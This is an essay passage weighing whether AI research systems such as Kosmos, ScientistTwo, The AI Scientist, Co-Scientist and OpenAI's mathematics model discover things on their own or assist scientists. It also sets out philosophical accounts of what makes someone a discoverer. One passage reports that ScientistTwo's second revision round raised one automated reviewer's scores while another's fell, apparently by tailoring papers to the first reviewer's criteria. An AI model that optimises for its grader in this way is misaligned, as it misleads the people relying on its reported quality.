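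Torres picks out one discovery from the Google paper, a way of using extra computation to improve an AI system's answers on a medical benchmark. A computer can score that quickly, so it is weak evidence of how the system copes with an ambiguous measurement that took months to get. Zitnik thinks biomedical agents still need to become able to learn from sparse, delayed and noisy feedback, and expects scientists to choose which experiments to pursue even when the loop between agent and experiment is closed.

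### Deciding what is worth discovering

Chenhao Tan (2025), in *The Mirage of Autonomous AI Scientists*, also thinks AI systems should assist scientists, but for a reason that does not depend on how capable the systems are. He points out that a tree does not prioritise climate research. Discoveries matter because people value them, and which problems are important depends on human needs and goals.

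Scientists also have limited time, money and attention, so someone has to keep deciding which ideas deserve them. If AI systems wrote millions of papers, a few might contain breakthroughs that nobody had time to find. Tan thinks people should focus on selecting ideas and evaluating results. Even if an AI became good at these choices, he says, nobody could hold it accountable for them. He built a website, hypogenic.ai, where scientists rate research ideas, so he has some stake in this view.

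Tan's argument does not depend on the limits of current models, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wants. A charity might ask for a malaria vaccine and leave every later scientific decision to an agent. The charity would have set the goal according to its values, but the agent could still have made the discovery. Tan would answer that people need to keep selecting throughout a project, because they have to decide which directions to abandon. But human scientists often work on problems that a funder or supervisor chose, and they still get credit for what they find. Tan gives a good reason for people to control the priorities of science, but he does not show that a system working within those priorities is only an assistant.

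Even researchers who expect much more autonomy often want people to keep this role. Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) describe a progression from assistants to "increasingly autonomous machine scientists" in *Autonomous scientific discovery*, but they expect people to remain central to framing problems, exercising critical judgement and taking responsibility.

### The column that Kosmos missed

Kosmos, an AI system built by Ludovico Mitchener and colleagues, shows how much a single human correction can matter. A user gives it a dataset and an open-ended objective. For up to 12 hours, it repeatedly analyses data, searches the literature and generates hypotheses, then combines its findings (*Kosmos*, 2025).

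张 describes how Philine Guckelberger, a molecular geneticist at Stanford, gave Kosmos a dataset with 30 million rows. Kosmos at first ignored a column that distinguished between two kinds of DNA region. After Guckelberger corrected the mistake, Kosmos found a feature of cancer cells that nobody had noticed before.

By the definitions used here, Kosmos was an assistant in this case, because a person judged its work and changed the analysis. Kosmos may still have done most of the work, and Guckelberger corrected it without giving it the answer. The case is weaker evidence that systems will always need such help. The information was already in the dataset, so a more careful agent could have used it, and human analysts overlook columns too. A single example also cannot show how often Kosmos makes this kind of mistake.

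### Whether better models will close the gap

Bisht and colleagues disagree with the many people who expect larger models with better tools to overcome these obstacles. They argue that a model cannot learn from more published successes what it would have learned from failed experiments. Better tools don't solve this either, because a search tool cannot find a failure that nobody wrote down, and a second agent that criticises hypotheses can only choose among the ones the first agent produced. Bisht and colleagues cite AlphaFold's success as support, because people had stated the problem and knew how to check the answer.

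The reply about failures is reasonable, but developers may not need to wait for scientists to publish them. Artificial failures can sometimes substitute for real ones, at least where successes are scarce. In a study that Bisht and colleagues cite, Alessandra Toniato and colleagues started with a model that predicted the outcomes of one family of chemical reactions with 52.9% accuracy. Further training on 22 successful reactions raised this to 54.9%. Accuracy reached 58.6% when they added 748 artificial failures and used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and penalises bad ones. The advantage disappeared when they had 220 successes to train on.

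Mathematics raises a more serious problem for their argument. Mathematicians also leave failed attempts out of their papers, the language models that work on proofs learn mostly from published text, and people usually choose the problems. If these obstacles ruled out autonomy, they should rule it out in mathematics too, but Bisht and colleagues accept that it is possible there. Fast and reliable checking seems to make up for them, because it lets a system try strange ideas with little effort and learn from its failures.

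This suggests that the argument depends mostly on physical tests being slow and ambiguous. If so, AI systems should become more autonomous wherever simulators or robotic laboratories make testing faster and more reliable. Bisht and colleagues recommend simulators for training, so they may largely agree. But a simulator helps only to the extent that it matches the real material, and for electrolytes, scientists are often still trying to improve that match.

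### Biased scientists and nominal supervision

Human scientists are biased too. They look for evidence that confirms their ideas and follow the consensus of their field. Bisht and colleagues say that the fair comparison is between an AI system and the whole scientific community, which has peer review, replication and reputations to correct mistakes. They argue that asking more AI systems would not provide the same correction if all of them tend to produce the same ideas.

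This comparison seems uneven, because a human discoverer does not have to match the whole community either. Other scientists can also review and replicate an AI system's results, as they would a colleague's. The similarity between models is a better reason for concern about science as a whole, because thousands of laboratories using the same few models could all overlook the same thing. How serious that would be depends on how varied scientists' own ideas are, which the experiment did not measure.

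Bisht and colleagues answer the objection that human supervision may become a formality by arguing that people will withdraw only from the parts of research where developers have overcome the obstacles. That would be sensible, but people may also withdraw because checking is tedious or because a competitor is moving faster. The projects Zou describes already leave the idea, the analysis and the writing mostly to an agent. Bisht and colleagues themselves cite a study by Bianchi and colleagues in which quality fell under full automation, and people do not always stop automating when quality falls.

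Their definition of a co-scientist makes it hard to notice when supervision has become a formality. A system counts as a co-scientist if people still specify the problem, operate the instruments, carry out the physical experiments, or interpret the results. An agent that chose its own question and explained the answer would still be a co-scientist if a technician had prepared the samples. A more informative test is whether the result would have been different without the person's scientific judgement. In Guckelberger's case it probably would have been, since Kosmos found the feature only after her correction.

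## The view that AI systems already make discoveries on their own

Some researchers think AI systems no longer need the kind of correction that Guckelberger gave Kosmos. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025), a survey led from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described AI systems as moving "from partial assistance to full scientific agency". In *ScientistTwo* (2026), Nam, Yoon and colleagues at Google called their system of the same name "not merely an assistive tool but an autonomous scientific pioneer".

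Jedlička (2026), of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues more cautiously in *Quo Vadis?* that AI is already "a significant participant in scientific research and discovery". He thinks the scientist's part can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it, and that people no longer necessarily supply the main creative contribution. But he accepts that current systems depend on people to formulate problems and evaluate results. He also says AI has produced nothing comparable to the discoveries that transformed whole sciences.

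Someone who sees AI systems as assistants could agree with most of this; the main disagreement is over the creative contribution. Jedlička thinks recent results refute the strongest form of the "stochastic parrot" thesis, which holds that language models only recombine the text they were trained on. We need to look at particular results to judge whether he is right and how far Nam and colleagues' stronger claim holds. For each result, we should ask who chose the question, who supplied the data and tools, who had the idea and who checked it.

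### ScientistTwo and 107 published papers

A user gives ScientistTwo a problem in machine learning, and a team of AI agents does the rest. The agents list the weaknesses of the best published method, propose ideas for fixing them, and rank the ideas by novelty. They test each promising idea on part of the data, then test the ones that do well on the full set. They use both the successes and the failures to propose the next ideas. They then remove parts of the winning method one at a time to see which cause the improvement, and write a paper. Another agent reviews the draft and scores it out of 10. If the score is below 8, further agents run extra experiments to answer the criticisms and revise the text.

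Nam and colleagues tested ScientistTwo on 107 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. The system started with each paper's problem and code, so people had already chosen the question, the datasets and the measures of success, and had built a working method for it to improve. ScientistTwo beat the published method in 86 cases. The average improvement was 25.2%, but the median was 7.7%, so a few large gains pull up the average.

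One of the papers was about making a language model forget particular training data. The human researchers' method scored 0.705 on the main measure, and ScientistTwo's first version scored 0.897. A reviewing agent judged that this was not good enough for a top conference, and the next version scored 0.916. A computer can calculate such scores without anyone's judgement, so they are good evidence that the system can find improvements by itself. However, a system that tries many ideas on the same benchmark will also find some that work only there.

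The claim that ScientistTwo writes papers as good as those of human experts has weaker support, because automated reviewers graded all the papers. One of them, ScholarPeer, had also critiqued the drafts during revision, while the other, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, had no part in the revisions. In a test on 49 papers, a second round of revision raised ScholarPeer's acceptance rate from 79.6% to 93.9%, but the Stanford reviewer's fell from 73.5% to 69.4%. That fall amounts to only two papers, but it suggests that the second round mostly tailored the papers to ScholarPeer's criteria.

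The comparison with people is also biased in the system's favour, because ScientistTwo's average includes only the 86 problems on which it succeeded. Even so, on problems taken from papers that one conference had selected as "spotlights", the Stanford reviewer accepted 69.4% of the system's papers and 96.9% of the human originals. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that ScientistTwo does not reach spotlight quality. It did well at improving methods that people had already shown to work. Such improvements are a large part of machine-learning research, but they are a narrow basis for calling the system a pioneer.

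### The AI Scientist and its accepted paper

Unlike ScientistTwo, The AI Scientist has received a favourable verdict from human reviewers. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with academic collaborators, and Chris Lu and colleagues described it in *Nature* in March 2026. A language model proposes ideas, searches the literature to see whether they are new, writes and runs the code, plots the results and writes a complete paper, which an automated reviewer then scores. The first version, from 2024, needed people to supply starter code for each research area. A later version worked without starter code and explored variations of an experiment as branches of a tree, continuing with the most promising ones.

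The team sent three of the system's manuscripts to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference in 2025. The organisers had agreed to the experiment, and the reviewers knew that some submissions might come from an AI but not which ones. Only one of the three passed peer review, although Jedlička writes that "manuscripts", in the plural, did. It received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, and the team withdrew it before publication, as planned. The paper described a failed attempt to help a neural network combine familiar parts in new ways. The system had added a penalty during training, but the network did no better.

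Negative results are legitimate findings, and this workshop specifically asked for them. But workshops accept a much larger share of submissions than the main conferences do, and Sakana's own team thought none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard. Nam and colleagues' automated reviewers, which apply a conference standard, gave three papers by the later version of The AI Scientist, probably the same three, average scores of only 2.0 and 2.5.

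The selection matters more than the scores. People gave the AI Scientist the workshop's broad theme, then chose which three manuscripts to submit from a larger set. The system's builders say in *AI Finds A Way* (2026) that it generated hundreds of papers in a week. If only a few of those are any good, whoever finds them is doing an essential part of the science. The people who chose the three manuscripts wrote none of the text, but without their choice the reviewers might have seen much worse papers.

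Human scientists also have far more ideas than they publish, but they usually choose between their ideas themselves, and The AI Scientist is not good at this. According to Jedlička, evaluations found that it often labelled its ideas as new when they were not, and that coding errors spoiled many of its experiments. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* calls the first version's insights "largely incremental" and says they were tightly limited by the code people had given it.

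*AI Finds A Way* offers some evidence on the other side. After the team released its first paper, a human researcher independently pursued and published one of the more creative ideas The AI Scientist had proposed. Jeff Clune, who worked on both The AI Scientist and *AI Finds A Way*, pointed out the similarity. This shows that the system can propose an idea that a specialist thinks worth pursuing, but it is one match from a very large number of ideas, noticed by someone who had helped build the system.

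### The yeast laboratory at Chalmers

The AI Scientist works entirely on computers, but in September 2026 Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden announced a system that tests its ideas on living yeast. In the announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), Ievgeniia Tiukova, one of the researchers, says that the system "actively generates new scientific knowledge" and does more than support people's decisions. Euronews' *Swedish researchers create an 'AI scientist'* (2026) reported that it could carry out the full scientific process "with minimal human input". Ross King, who built Adam, is the study's senior author.

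*Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from a database of about 60,000 facts about yeast, which the researchers assembled from public sources. A logic-learning program searches the database for patterns, such as a group of strains that all grow poorly in lithium chloride. A statistical model then looks for links between these patterns and the amounts of different amino acids that another laboratory had measured in 4,678 strains. This produced 1,933 hypotheses.

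For example, the system found that strains with poor resistance to lithium tended to contain less of the amino acid arginine, which suggested that extra arginine would help yeast withstand lithium. Agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote several plans to test the idea, picked the best one and turned it into instructions for the laboratory's robots. As a control, the plan included a different amino acid that the model had not linked to lithium. The robots grew the yeast for 20 hours, measured its growth and prepared samples for an instrument to measure the chemicals inside the cells. In this case the prediction failed. Lithium reduced growth by 84.6%, and arginine entered the cells but made little difference.

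The table shows all nine hypotheses the researchers report. Each percentage is the change in growth per millimole per litre of the added compound, beyond the separate effects of the compound and the stress.

| Compound added | Source of stress | Predicted growth | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | Caffeine | Less | 19.0% less |
| Glutamate | Spermine | Less | 4.6% less |
| Glutamate | Formic acid | Less | 9.5% more |
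| Glutamine | Acetic acid | More | 4.3% less |
| Lysine | Concentrated sucrose | Less | 8.9% more |
| Arginine | Lithium | More | Little effect |
| Proline | Lactic acid | More | Little effect |
| Aminoadipate | Formic acid | More | 7% more |
| Proline | Formic acid | Less | No decrease |

Six of the nine tests found a clear effect, and three of those six effects went in the predicted direction, which is what coin tosses would achieve on average. Nine tests are too few to show that the system's predictions are no better than guesses, but they give little reason to think the predictions are better.

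The experiments did reveal new facts about yeast, though. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that nobody had described the interaction between arginine and caffeine before, and an unexpected result can be as informative as a correct prediction. When glutamate and formic acid did not behave as predicted, the system analysed the chemicals in those cells to find which were associated with better growth. The next experiment tested aminoadipate, the highest-ranked chemical that the laboratory had in stock, and showed that it partly protected yeast from formic acid, which was also new. This is a closed loop of a kind Zitnik says is still rare in biomedicine. The result needs some caution, however, because aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast on their own.

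The system tested its last hypothesis, about proline and formic acid, by searching its own records instead of running an experiment. Proline had already served as the control in the aminoadipate experiment and had not decreased resistance, so the hypothesis could be given the lowest priority.

People still prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, sometimes moved plates between machines, and carried files between computers that were not on the same network. They also checked each experimental plan for safety. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that the work is "not fully automated", but that it needed no intellectual input from people beyond defining the system's scope and limits.

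That exception is broad, because the researchers chose yeast, decided which facts went into the database and fixed the form of the hypotheses. They also set the rule for choosing between hypotheses, which was to take the strongest one for each amino acid. Deciding that every hypothesis will link a nutrient to a source of stress is an important scientific decision, unlike carrying a plate across the room. King himself says in Wik's article that people remain essential for setting priorities and interpreting the wider significance of results. The Chalmers system is best described as autonomous within a small area that people defined, much as Adam was.

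### Co-Scientist and the gene-transfer hypothesis

Google's Co-Scientist produced a more interesting idea than any of the yeast hypotheses, but how much of it was new is debatable. The idea concerns bacteriophages, or phages, viruses that typically have a head that holds their DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Bacteria also carry stretches of DNA called cf-PICIs, which can spread genes for antibiotic resistance. These can build their own heads but not tails. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs could turn up in many species of bacteria, even though a given tail usually fits only some of them.

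The Imperial College London researchers already had an answer when they asked Co-Scientist. According to Imperial's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, they chose a topic they had been pondering for over ten years and had recently investigated in unpublished experiments. Penadés explained that his team needed to ask the system questions the team had already explored, so that they could judge its response.

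Co-Scientist uses several agents. One generates hypotheses, another criticises them using web searches, and another compares them in pairs. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which rises when it wins a comparison and falls when it loses. Other agents modify the strongest hypotheses, and the new versions join the comparisons. After two days, the top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs attach themselves to tails from many different phages, which lets them enter more species. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) says that this "precisely matched" the Imperial team's main discovery and that the system had received only minimal background information.

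However, the background given to Co-Scientist contained much of the answer. It included a 2023 paper by the Imperial team on how these elements steal phage tails to spread. When the paper came out, the researchers thought that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. They later found that it could also pick up tails floating outside the cell. Penadés has said that everything the system needed "was already published, but in different bits".

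Co-Scientist may therefore have reached the right answer partly because it did not take into account the assumption that had held the researchers back. It is hard to know how much credit it deserves. People often make discoveries by giving up a false assumption, but they usually have some reason to doubt it. Unless Co-Scientist also had such a reason, its success was luck rather than insight, and the same omission would produce wrong answers where the assumption was true.

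Reports of the case often mislead by comparing the system's two days with the researchers' ten years, which included the experiments that showed the hypothesis was correct. Co-Scientist did none of those experiments, and without them its top-ranked answer would have been a plausible but untested suggestion. Penadés also said that the system's four other hypotheses made sense and that one had never occurred to his team. That hypothesis is a better test of what Co-Scientist can add, because nobody knew whether it was true.

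Critics have made similar complaints about Co-Scientist's work on leukaemia drugs. According to Jedlička, the chemist Derek Lowe argues that people contributed much more to that work than the paper acknowledges, and that one supposedly new approach had a history that the paper did not cite. Clinical Laboratory International reports a commentary by Olivier Elemento, who says the successful hypotheses from Co-Scientist and a similar system, Robin, largely recombine facts from the literature.

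Recombining known facts can produce a discovery. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers linked fish oil to changes in blood viscosity, while another linked blood viscosity to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder. Nobody had published the connection between fish oil and the syndrome. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* treats this as a classic example of finding a new hypothesis that was implicit in the literature. Elemento's point shows that Co-Scientist's discovery is of the same kind, but if Swanson deserves credit for his, that does not rule out credit for Co-Scientist.

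Google does not claim that Co-Scientist is autonomous. Gottweis and colleagues describe it as a "scientist-in-the-loop" system, and Google DeepMind (2026) is releasing it to researchers as an experimental tool for generating hypotheses. On the leukaemia project, for example, cancer specialists received the system's 30 top-ranked candidates and chose which drugs to test. Three of the first five reduced the survival of cancer cells in the laboratory.

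### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, a system can supply much more of the result. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) says the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt.

The single prompt makes it easier to judge who had the ideas. A mathematician who talks to a model for weeks can help it a great deal without meaning to, just by showing interest in one approach and doubt about another, and their contributions are then hard to separate. If someone states the problem once and the model returns a proof, the person has had almost no opportunity to help beyond choosing and wording the problem.

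The model made progress on about 9% of the problems. For most purposes this low rate does not count against it, because a correct proof is correct however many other problems the model failed to solve, and a proof checker can identify it without relying on anyone's mathematical taste. If a system instead writes hundreds of scientific papers and people pick out the few good ones, their judgement is part of the result, as it was with The AI Scientist. The rate does matter to someone who wants to predict how the model will do on a new problem.

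However, only about 45% of the papers came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to verify every step. Readers of the other 400 or so papers have to rely on mathematicians to check the arguments. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error, the kind of mistake that proof checkers are good at catching.

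Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a particular statement, but a person still has to check that the statement means the same as the original problem, because a small change in a definition can turn a hard question into an easy one. This check is much less work than finding the proof, and a person can do it without contributing any of the proof's ideas.

Three withdrawals out of 722 is low, although one day was too short to find every error. It matters more that whole arguments came from the model. Bisht and colleagues could accept this without giving up their position, since they exempt fields with fast and reliable checking. The fact that the model produced whole arguments is harder to reconcile with the view that language models can only help people develop ideas they already had.

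### The spanning-tree algorithm

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song have been unusually frank about their own contribution to another result. On 23 November 2026, they posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company wants to connect a set of towns by cable and knows what each possible link would cost. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects all the towns.

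A simple way to find one is to go through the links from cheapest to most expensive, keeping each link unless it would connect two towns that are already connected. This always gives the right answer, but sorting the links by cost takes time that grows slightly faster than their number. Computer scientists wanted to know whether an algorithm could always solve the problem in linear time, that is, in time proportional to the number of links.

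In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found an algorithm that takes linear time on average but relies on random choices. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one that makes no random choices and whose running time is linear except for an extra factor, which grows without limit but so slowly that it would stay below 5 for any network that could physically exist. The new algorithm removes that factor without using randomness, which settles a question that had been open for decades.

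Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes Khanna and his co-authors on how they got the result. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they themselves verified, simplified and clarified the argument.

This is only their own account, but there is good reason to believe it. Researchers have an incentive to exaggerate their contribution to an important result, and these three did the opposite. They also know the subject well enough to recognise a new idea. A similar statement from OpenAI would be weaker evidence, because a company has an incentive to exaggerate what its own model has done.

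The authors' remaining work was still valuable. Simplifying a proof makes it easier for others to find mistakes and to use the method elsewhere, and all three took responsibility for its correctness. But the question here, as with Guckelberger and Kosmos, is whether the result would have been different without their scientific judgement. By their account, the paper would have been harder to read and people would have had less reason to trust it, but the main ideas would have been the same.

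In this case, people put their names to a model's ideas. A few days later, according to the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras*, Anthropic posted a mathematics paper signed by Claude.

### Comparing the contributions

The table lists the main contributions in the five cases. It leaves out ScientistTwo, whose entry would look similar to The AI Scientist's, except that people gave ScientistTwo a more specific problem and automated reviewers judged the papers.

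| Case | Who chose the question | Who supplied data and tools | Who had the idea | Who or what checked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | People set a theme, and the system chose a topic within it | People provided the software and computing | The system | The system's own experiments, then people who selected and reviewed papers |
| Chalmers yeast laboratory | People set the scope, and the system chose the hypotheses | People built the database and the laboratory | The system | Robots and statistical tests |
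| Co-Scientist on gene transfer | The Imperial team | Other scientists' papers and the team's own | The system, building closely on the team's earlier paper | The team's own experiments |
| OpenAI's manuscripts | People | Earlier mathematics | The model | Lean for about 45% of papers, and people |
| Spanning-tree algorithm | People | Earlier computer science | The model, according to the authors | The authors |

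The ideas column is the most uniform, since a system produced the specific idea in all five cases. It is therefore no longer plausible that people must always supply the idea. But the ideas differ greatly in quality. The yeast hypotheses came from a fixed procedure and were right about half the time, while the spanning-tree algorithm solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve for decades. The mathematics best supports the claim that AI systems make discoveries, because the idea there was most clearly both new and good.

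The cases also differ in how much of the checking the system could do. Co-Scientist could rank its hypotheses but could not find out whether any of them were true. The Chalmers system could, but only for questions its robots could test. In mathematics, a model can produce both a proof and the code that lets a computer verify it, in which case the idea and the evidence for it both come from the system.

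Choosing the problem is the stage that has changed least. The AI Scientist and the yeast laboratory made some choices of their own within limits that people set, and in the two mathematical cases people chose the problems outright. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says more generally that current systems usually work in domains chosen by people and rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

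### Whether it matters who posed the problem

We do not normally think less of a discovery because someone else asked the question. Pierre de Fermat wrote down his last theorem around 1637 and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but nobody calls Wiles Fermat's assistant. The same holds when the question comes from a machine. In the 1980s, a program called Graffiti, written by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, produced conjectures about networks. Fan Chung proved one of them in 1988, and the theorem is credited to her. If posing the problem were the main part of the discovery, most of that credit would go to Graffiti.

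Wiles chose to spend years on Fermat's theorem when he could have worked on something else, and he had to judge that it had become possible to prove. A model that receives a list of 4,000 problems did not decide that any of them was worth solving. Wiles therefore did more of the research than the model did, but this does not seem to affect who discovered the proof, any more than it does when a scientist works on a problem that a supervisor chose.

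A better objection is that posing a problem is sometimes most of the work, and outside mathematics it often is. Before anyone could ask Co-Scientist how cf-PICIs reach so many species, the researchers had to find out that these elements exist, that they make their own heads but not their own tails, and that the same ones appear in different bacteria. Once the question was clear enough to put to the system, it already suggested that the answer involved the tails. The Imperial team had itself made several of the discoveries that the answer depended on.

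Finding a linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees is very different, because understanding the question, which anyone who has taken an introductory algorithms course can do, barely helps in answering it. The problem also had a fixed standard of success, so nobody had to decide afterwards whether the answer was interesting enough to count. The credit given to the person who poses a problem should therefore depend on how much of the answer the question already contains. The spanning-tree question contained very little of it, and GPT-6.2 Astra supplied nearly all the rest.

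Tan could reply that the problem matters only because people care about it. The new algorithm will save hardly any computing time, since Chazelle's was already so close to linear. It is important because people have spent decades trying to find out what is possible. But the same is true of human work. Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had few immediate practical uses, and it was famous largely because so many mathematicians had failed to prove the theorem.

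By the definitions used here, a system is an assistant if people choose its question, so GPT-6.2 Astra was an assistant in the spanning-tree project. That term fits the project as a whole, because people decided what to work on and judged the result, but it poorly describes how the algorithm came about, because the people who wrote the paper say that its main ideas were not theirs. A system can therefore make a discovery without being an autonomous discoverer. Bisht and colleagues are right that current systems rarely carry out a whole inquiry on their own, but Nam and colleagues are right that, in mathematics at least, "assistive tool" no longer adequately describes what some of them do.

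## Whether a discoverer must understand the discovery

Some philosophers would deny that GPT-6.2 Astra discovered the spanning-tree algorithm, even if every idea in it came from the model. They think a discoverer needs certain mental abilities as well as a new result. Duede and Friedman call this the Cognitivist view and argue against it in *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery* (2025).

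In 1974, farmers digging a well near Xi'an, in China, struck broken pieces of clay figures. Archaeologists worked out that the pieces belonged to the Terracotta Army, buried to guard the tomb of China's first emperor. The farmers found the figures first, but most people would not say that they made a scientific discovery. Cognitivists start from this reasonable intuition, which they explain by saying that the farmers used no archaeological skill in finding the figures.

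### Abilities a discoverer might need

Bergamaschi Ganapini (2025), in *Can AI Make Scientific Discoveries?*, argues that current AI models cannot make discoveries independently. Duede and Friedman quote two principles from her article. Under the competence principle, a finding counts as a discovery only if it is linked to the finder's competence in the relevant field. Duede and Friedman take this to mean that the finder either reached the result by reasoning suited to the field or can explain why it matters. The meta-reflection principle adds that the finder must have "reflective insights of their own competence". Anyone who meets this requirement has some idea of what their methods can and cannot show.

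She writes that AI does not "yet" have the competence and self-reflection that discovery requires. Her argument is therefore partly about the models available when she wrote, and better models could make it out of date.

Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, asks whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, solves problems creatively by the standards that psychologists apply to animals. One standard is the ability to plan. For example, some ravens, the first time they encounter food hanging from a long string, pull it up in stages and hold each length of string underfoot. AlphaGo does something similar when it simulates many possible games before making a move.

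The other standard is an understanding of general properties that carries over to new situations. For example, a person might realise that a box of tacks could be pinned to a wall as a shelf for a candle. AlphaGo does not meet this standard. People who know standard Go can usually adjust to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points to a player who holds all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot.

Duede and Friedman turn this into a domain knowledge principle, under which a discovery must result partly from a broad understanding of the field. Halina doesn't make this claim. She leaves open how creative problem solving relates to scientific discovery, and she thinks AlphaGo transformed how people understand Go without any general understanding, which helps Duede and Friedman's case more than it hurts it. They also say that a later program, AlphaZero, excels at generality. Halina points out that AlphaZero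 can learn chess, shogi or Go, but it has to train separately for each and cannot use what it learned in one game to play another.

Stuart (2019), in *The Role of Imagination in Social Scientific Discovery*, distinguishes a discovery from the event that prompts it. Alexander Fleming left some dishes of bacteria uncovered, and mould grew on one and cleared the bacteria around it. In Stuart's view, Fleming discovered penicillin only when he interpreted what he saw. An interpretation counts as a scientific discovery if it is new and correctly solves a significant theoretical problem.

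Stuart accepts that machines can do this in a simple sense, by sorting results into categories and working on problems that people have told them matter. He doubts that they can make some discoveries in social science. In the 1970s the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter found that secretaries at a corporation rarely won promotion because they had developed skills that suited only one boss. To reach a conclusion like this, a researcher must interpret what people say and do. Someone who says "I'm fine" may not be fine, and Stuart thinks it takes imagination to consider what else they might mean.

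Only Bergamaschi Ganapini argues directly that AI systems cannot yet make discoveries. Halina and Stuart doubt that AI systems have narrower abilities, and neither gives a reason to deny that GPT-6.2 Astra discovered an algorithm.

### Revealing a gap or bridging one

Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is anyone or anything that reveals or bridges an epistemic gap, meaning a gap in what people know. This definition sets no conditions on the discoverer's mind. A discoverer reveals a gap by finding something that existing knowledge cannot accommodate, such as X-rays, and bridges a gap by solving a problem that people had already identified. In 2004, for example, Neil Shubin, Edward Daeschler and Farish Jenkins found the fossil of Tiktaalik, an animal with features of both fish and land vertebrates, after years of searching Arctic rocks for such a creature.

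It also has to explain why the farmers were not discoverers. Duede and Friedman say that the digging exposed the figures by accident, and that an accident is not a success at revealing a gap. This gives the right answer, but it depends heavily on what counts as a "success". In one sense the farmers did reveal a gap, because scholars had to revise their accounts of burial under the Qin dynasty. By Duede and Friedman's account, though, the farmers did not recognise the clay as something that called for an explanation. Recognising this is a mental ability, even if a modest one.

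### What Bell Burnell knew

Duede and Friedman's main counterexample to the Cognitivists is Jocelyn Bell Burnell's discovery of pulsars in 1967. She was a second-year PhD student at Cambridge when she noticed odd marks on the chart from a new radio telescope. The marks came from a pulsar, a star-like object that sends out regular pulses of radio waves. Duede and Friedman say that she could not explain the marks and learned their significance from others, including her supervisor, Antony Hewish. They argue that if discovery required competence, she would not have discovered the pulsar, and that this conclusion is absurd.

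Bell Burnell could be competent without a theory of pulsars, though. She had spent two years helping to build the telescope, according to the University of Cambridge's *Journeys of Discovery*. The chart recorder produced about 100 feet of paper a day, and she had no computer to analyse it. In slides from a later talk, she says that the signal took up a quarter of an inch in the 400 feet that covered one scan of the sky, and that it appeared only a fifth of the times the telescope observed that region. The signal therefore made up roughly one part in 100,000 of the chart. Someone who did not know what the telescope normally recorded would almost certainly have missed it.

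The next steps also took skill. Cambridge University Library's *Susan Jocelyn Bell Burnell (b. 1943)* describes how she made the chart paper move faster, which spread out the scruff until it showed regular pulses. The slides list the other explanations that had to be ruled out. Like the stars, the signal returned about four minutes earlier each day, which local radio interference would not be expected to do. A separate telescope and receiver also detected it, so the equipment was not at fault.

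This is reasoning suited to radio astronomy, and it is enough to meet the competence principle as Duede and Friedman quote it. Their counterexample depends on asking for more, the "deep, disciplinary competence" of an established astronomer. Their discussion of meta-reflection has the same problem. They suggest that her only reflective insight was that she did not know what to think, since the marks could have come from interference, a malfunction or her own error. But recognizing these ways she might be wrong is a fairly good example of insight into her own competence.

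The discovery of the pulsar is stronger evidence against the domain knowledge principle. Bell Burnell noticed that the signal differed from everything else on the chart, which required knowing one instrument well more than it required a broad command of astrophysics. Her case shows that a discoverer can start with narrow knowledge and without understanding what she has found, but not that she can do without competence altogether.

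### A packing rule and a calculator

Duede and Friedman's example of a discovery by a machine comes from a 2024 paper by Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues on the bin-packing problem, which is to fit items of different sizes into as few bins as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time, and each must go into a bin before the next arrives.

There are two standard rules. Suppose an item of size 3 arrives and the open bins have room for 7, 4 and 9, in that order. The first-fit rule puts the item in the first bin with enough room, which is the one with room for 7. The best-fit rule puts it in the bin that will have the least space left over, which is the one with room for 4. This leaves a gap of 1, which may be too small for anything that comes later.

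Romera-Paredes and colleagues used a language model trained on computer code, with no special training in mathematics. They gave it a packing program that was missing the function that scores how desirable each bin is for the next item. The model wrote a version of this function, and a second program used it to pack a test sequence and counted the bins. The system saved the versions that worked and gave the model some of the best to improve on. It repeated this cycle about a million times.

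The result was a rule that nobody had considered before. It gives every bin a score, then adjusts the score of the bin that best-fit would choose, multiplying it by the size of the item and subtracting the fourth power of the space that would be left over. For a gap of 1 it subtracts only 1 point, but for a gap of 3 it subtracts 81. The item therefore tends to go in that bin when the fit is very close, and otherwise often goes in a roomier one. This avoids many of the small gaps that are hard to fill.

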